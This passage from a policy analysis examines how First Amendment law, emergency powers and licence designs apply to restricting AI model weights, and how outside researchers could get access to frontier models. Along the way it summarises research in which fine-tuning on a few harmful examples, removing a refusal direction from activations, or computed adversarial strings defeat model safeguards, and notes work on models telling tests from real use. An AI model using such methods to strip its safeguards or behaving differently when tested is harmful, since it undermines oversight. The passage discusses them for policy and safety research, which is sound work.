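Opponents of these controls base their First Amendment arguments mainly on what a model produces. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The Supreme Court applied that right to foreign propaganda in 1965, so it might cover answers from a Chinese model. He also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected editorial judgement. He argues that developers make similar choices when they select training data and set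 a model's guardrails. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, would apply the toughest constitutional test to laws aimed at large language models.

Barthold's argument from listeners is the stronger of his two, and Rozenshtein partly concedes it. He accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not speech. A limit on weights might likewise violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. Rozenshtein answers that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer works when the developer offers hosted access, but a small laboratory or university may not have the servers to do so. A law restricting weights would therefore be legally safer if it left users another way to use the model lawfully.

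The editorial argument is weaker against a narrow safety law, such as a ban on publishing models that can attack power companies, because the ban applies whatever opinions a developer gave its model. By contrast, even the *Lawfare* article accepts that courts would strike down a law forbidding models to criticise the government.

### Lawsuits since 2025

Recent lawsuits have touched on the question without answering it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

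In September 2026 a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. The ruling gives some support to laws aimed at one harmful function, but it concerned a temporary order and did not involve the publication of model weights.

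In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on different grounds, finding that officials had punished the company for its public criticism (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The government had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government may appeal, and Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* warns that a related case in Washington could be decided differently. If Lin's reasoning holds, a developer could challenge a licence refusal as retaliation for its opinions even if model weights were not speech.

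No court appears to have ruled on whether the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models violated free speech. Dean Ball, who wrote the model statute on AI transparency, expected the courts to settle the matter, but he wanted developers' allies to find better arguments than the slogan "code is speech", according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

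A president might try to restrict weights without a new law by declaring a national emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to block many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. But an amendment from Representative Howard Berman, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from using the act to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

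The amendment helped defeat President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions partly because they would have indirectly regulated the videos users shared.

It is unclear whether weights are "informational materials". The phrase "regardless of format" favours a broad reading, but the statute's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or hear. The Treasury's Iran sanctions rules also deny the exemption to software covered by the export regulations.

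Even if weights qualified, the amendment might be little help to an American developer whose weights were on the control list, because it has an exception for exports that other laws already control for reasons such as national security. The exception does not cover imports, so the amendment would be a more serious obstacle to an emergency order against downloading Chinese open-weight models.

The amendment probably would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June. The government's letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*), which the amendment does not limit. The amendment also does not stop Congress from passing a new law on model weights, which would only have to satisfy the Constitution.

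### A ban, a licence and a duty to report

The table gives estimates of how three designs would fare, depending on how a court treated model weights. The ban and the licence apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Design | Weights are not speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing | Probably valid | Doubtful | Almost certainly invalid |
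| Licence with deadlines and court review | Probably valid | Probably valid | Depends on the evidence about each model |
| Duty to test and report | Probably valid if limited to facts | Probably valid if limited to facts | Doubtful if it demands opinions |

The ban is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would reduce it directly, as the Sixth Circuit explained in Junger's case. A developer could therefore raise marginal risk in court, arguing that the ban achieves little if equally capable foreign weights are available.

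Mark and Scher expect courts to accept limits on publishing dangerous models, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of a planned attack. The comparison is imperfect because the ban covered help coordinated with named groups, while a developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone. The decision would better support a law against giving a dangerous model to such a group than a general ban on publishing one.

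A licence is easier to defend because an official has to examine each model and give reasons for a refusal. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give models strong free speech protection, and to include clear criteria, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. S.5616, the 2024 Senate bill, falls short because its 90-day limit starts only when the office accepts a developer's notice, and its internal appeal goes to the Commerce Secretary. The gap in the time limit is much like the one created by referral to the president in *Bernstein*. In 1971 the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as giving officials 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to finish it. Testing a model takes longer than checking an import for obscenity, but nine months of official review would be hard to justify.

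If an office misses its deadline, the safest rule is to keep the weights private, but *Freedman* favours letting the developer publish. Congress could satisfy both by barring publication for 45 days and requiring the office to sue within that time if it wanted a longer delay. A judge would then have 30 days to decide, with the weights still private. If the office did not sue, the developer could publish on day 46, so the office would need enough staff to meet the deadline.

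The administration's current arrangement would be harder to defend if it became mandatory. Conner (2026) noted in October in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published its framework for reviewing models. Secret criteria give officials the kind of unlimited discretion that the *Bernstein* panel condemned.

A duty to test and report leaves developers free to publish, but it raises a separate problem by forcing them to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the more lenient rules for commercial speech apply because the summaries help customers choose between products. That reasoning applies more clearly to a company selling hosted access than to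 a university that gives its model weights away.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit and wants strict scrutiny. A broad win could endanger safety reporting laws in California, Illinois and New York, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. In 2024 the same court largely sided with technology companies against two other California laws. One made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, and the other made online services assess whether their content might harm children. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by asking for test results and security measures, which are facts, and leaving any judgement about whether the model is too dangerous to publish to the government.

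## Access for outside researchers

Courts are more likely to accept a limit on publishing weights if people still have another lawful way to use the model. How useful that alternative is to researchers depends on how much access it gives them, since some safety studies need only a paid account and others need the weights themselves. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft that preceded it would give academic researchers a general right to either kind of access.

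### Four levels of access

| Level | What a researcher can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send questions and record the answers | Checking whether a model can recognise a test |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model through the developer's service | Checking how easily retraining removes refusals |
| Internal activations | Read and change the numbers a model computes as it works | Finding what makes a model refuse |
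| Full weights | Run, edit and retrain the model without anyone's permission | Checking whether a safeguard survives tampering |

Needham and colleagues needed only ordinary queries to study whether models can tell tests from normal use, because they just had to show hosted models transcripts and record the replies. But this method leaves the developer's filters between the researcher and the model, so if a request fails, the researcher may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

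Hosted fine-tuning can reveal more serious faults. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with many kinds of harmful request. The researchers had no access to the weights, but they could do the work only because OpenAI sold fine-tuning for that model.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded them in 13 open-weight models reading harmful and harmless requests, and found one pattern that distinguished the two. Removing the pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A developer could let outsiders run such experiments on its servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service based at Northeastern University,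 already does this for large open-weight models.

Sending all the activations to researchers would be harder. A model with 120 layers that computes 16,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 3.8 megabytes for every token. The activations for a 2,000-token answer would take up nearly 8 gigabytes, as much as the text of a million such answers. A developer that limits outgoing data to stop theft of its weights could not allow many downloads of that size. It would have to run the researcher's analysis itself and send back only the results.

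Some research does require access to the weights. In 2024 another team led by Qi tested safeguards for open-weight models that, according to their inventors, survived retraining. Small changes to the retraining procedure often defeated them. Researchers could not have found this through a hosted service that offered only one fixed method of fine-tuning, but an attacker who downloads a model can use any method.

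It is harder to establish how much research depends on model weights. GitHub (2024) told the government that widely available weights support research and safety, but the company's business depends on people sharing software. In 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed more than 250 papers whose methods required weights and sorted the uses into seven kinds. The review is good evidence that the uses are varied, but it doesn't show what share of AI research would stop without weights, because the center chose papers that needed them.

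### Researchers under the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives excludes from deployment a developer's sharing of a model for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". This exclusion covers a computer scientist who measures how well the model hacks. It probably doesn't cover a psychologist who uses the model to imitate survey respondents, since the psychologist is studying people. Whether it covers a team testing a new way to read activations is less clear, because the team is mainly interested in the method and uses the model only as a test case.

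The consequence is modest. If sharing an unreleased model counts as deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it shares the model. A developer that wants to keep the model secret would therefore give the computer scientist access and refuse the other two. Congress could fix this by extending the exception to research by named institutions.

The exception might also help researchers during an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary suspended only a model's deployment, its developer could still share it with evaluators, who might find out how to make it safe. An order that also suspended development might stop their work, so the Secretary should state in each order whether safety testing may continue.

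Another clause would let a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons send its transparency report to the Under Secretary and delay publishing it until a wider release. During a long limited release, dozens of companies might be using the model while independent researchers had no official information about it.

Academics could get deeper access by working for an independent verification organization (IVO). The bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist group, such as a university laboratory, which would then have to follow the IVO's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A laboratory that takes money from AI companies might not qualify. A laboratory that qualified might see unredacted records but be unable to publish what it learned, even in a doctoral thesis.

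States could not easily require the missing access themselves. The July text would bar new state requirements that developers provide models, weights or training data for outside evaluation of catastrophic risks. Trahan's November revision would displace only weaker state laws, so it might leave room for a state research-access law.

### US-based maintainers and foreign researchers

The June discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) included one compulsory access scheme. Large developers would have to give the people who maintain critical open-source software access to frontier models with cybersecurity or software engineering abilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which software was critical, and developers could impose "reasonable controls". The scheme would end after three years unless Congress renewed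 it.

Maintainers applying for help with security "must be based in the United States", and the section gives nothing to researchers in general. Cybersecurity Dive expects the scheme to help open-source projects considerably, since they have struggled with a flood of bug reports produced with AI. But software is often used outside the country where its maintainer lives. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products, lives in Sweden. He could not apply as an individual, although American companies would benefit if he found a flaw first. A better rule would admit maintainers in allied countries whose software is widely used in the United States.

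Export rules restrict access by nationality instead, so they can exclude people who work in American laboratories. The June order on Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. A university group with a shared account and students from six countries could have to remove half its members from a project at short notice.

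Export law exempts the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The exemption wouldn't cover controlled weights that a company lent to a laboratory, and the laboratory could lose the exemption by giving the company a broad veto over publication. Published weights are outside the export rules. For a laboratory with foreign students, an open-weight model is therefore legally the safest one to study, even if a closed model would suit the research better. A research licence could reduce this problem by approving a whole project team by name, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did for the foreign staff of listed organisations in late June.

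### Protection for good-faith testing

A researcher looking for ways around a model's safeguards has to send the same requests a criminal would, and the developer may close the researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms. In March 2024 more than 300 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. These protections are often called a safe harbour.

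Existing protections mostly shield researchers from prosecution and do little to stop companies from suspending their accounts. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind companies. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused AI researchers an exemption from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks, after the Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

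The bills would do little for outside researchers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the public, and the text doesn't protect outside testers from being sued or losing their accounts. The June draft protected whistleblowers only if they were employees or independent contractors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. An outside academic could still lose her account for reporting a flaw.

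Congress could protect testers who use their own accounts, do not attack other people's systems, and tell the developer about a flaw before publishing it. The developer could still suspend an account while it investigated, but would have to restore it within a set period, such as ten days, unless it could show that the tester had acted in bad faith. Criminals would claim to be researchers. Requiring testers to register through a university or professional body would filter out most of them, but would also exclude some capable amateurs.

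Since June, developers have had another reason to be wary of outside testing, because the suspension of Claude Fable 5 began with a flaw that Amazon's researchers had found. A company that expects the next reported flaw to lead to a suspension will be slower to give outside researchers access. Fixed rules on when a reported flaw justifies a suspension would therefore help researchers as well as developers.

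### Public computing and secure rooms

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation programme that began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers computing power and data. The June draft would have given it a permanent basis in law, using text from Obernolte's earlier CREATE AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Researchers, institutions, government bodies and small companies could use it.

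Computing at this scale can support a lot of safety research. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, running a model with 400 billion weights on eight chips costs about $11,500 a month. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights, the size of O'Brien and colleagues' model, on 500 billion tokens would cost about $29,000. A public programme could pay for hundreds of such projects for less than the $167 million needed to train the larger hypothetical model once.

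But chips are a poor substitute for open release, because a researcher also needs a model to run on them. If developers stopped publishing capable weights, NAIRR's users would have only older or smaller models. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the draft would let NAIRR accept cash, services and property from companies. A developer could donate hosted access to its best model. This would be useful, but a scientist might hesitate to embarrass the company providing the access. NAIRR should allocate donated access itself and not tell the donor in advance what each project is about.

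A secure facility is the closest substitute for giving outside researchers a copy of closed weights. The Census Bureau already lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in guarded rooms, where staff check the results before releasing them. A similar room could let a visiting team retrain a frontier model or read its activations without taking a copy away. The June draft asked for recommendations on secure computing at the National Science Foundation, but for restricted federal data rather than weights.

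The draft's testing programme at the national laboratories would be less open. Companies could volunteer their models, but only the company and the programme's staff could see information that the company marked confidential. Everyone else would get combined results with the names removed, so a researcher could not check a finding about a particular model. The FRONTIER Act's rules for annual auditors have a similar drawback, since a developer could forbid note-taking. That may suit an audit, but scientists have to record their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

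### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use. Partners had to use the model for defensive security, so a university group studying deception or bias had no obvious way to get access.

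OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely. It started with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got access to the model's full hacking abilities, although OpenAI planned to extend that access through its Daybreak programme.

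Nearly every independent researcher had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish about Mythos Preview. Anyone who could pay could study how Astra reasons, flatters or misleads, but researchers outside the small group could not measure its most dangerous skill. Astra's terms were much better for most academic work. Both companies kept the weights, so researchers could not retrain either model by their own methods.

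The companies no longer fully control who is on their access lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the administration now decides who may join Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House calls participation voluntary. A U.S. House of Representatives letter on flaws discovered by AI cites an April *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos.

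Under the official process, outside researchers get access late, if at all. The June executive order provides for the government to preview a covered model before any "trusted partner" gets it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The administration finished its framework for these models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, so a laboratory that wants to apply can't find out what would make it eligible.

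People without permission can also gain access to a restricted model. The same House letter cites a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos by 21 April, two weeks after its announcement. Anthropic could at least revoke those users' access.

### Whether vetted access gives enough scrutiny

Opponents of restriction argue that if people can't download a model, fewer will examine it and more of its faults will go unnoticed. The chance that at least one of several independent teams finds a particular fault can be calculated with the same formula as the risk of misuse by many holders.

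| Chance that one team finds the fault | 5 teams | 50 teams | 500 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Fifty vetted teams are almost as likely to find a fairly visible fault as the whole world would be, and giving them access adds far less risk than a public release. Having hundreds of teams makes a large difference when the fault is obscure. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, but fifty security companies that all look for software flaws may miss the same sign of deception. A programme therefore gains more from adding a different kind of researcher than from adding another similar firm.

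Finding a flaw is also more useful when the developer still controls the model and can fix it for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable. But open weights can help researchers find flaws in closed models too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of text that defeated safeguards, and the same strings often worked on ChatGPT. Researchers can do much of this work on a model a few months behind the frontier. A temporary limit on only the most dangerous weights would therefore hinder research fairly little, while a broad or permanent one would leave academics studying models increasingly unlike those in use.

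Vetted access could replace most of the scrutiny lost under a narrow limit, but Glasswing and Daybreak, which were designed to protect software, are too small and specialised to provide that scrutiny. A law that restricts weights could require developers to give access to a set number of research teams, chosen by an outside body such as the National Science Foundation. Some teams would need to fine-tune the model and examine its activations as well as query it. The developer could have 30 days to request the removal of details that would help an attacker, but no power to stop a team from publishing an embarrassing result.
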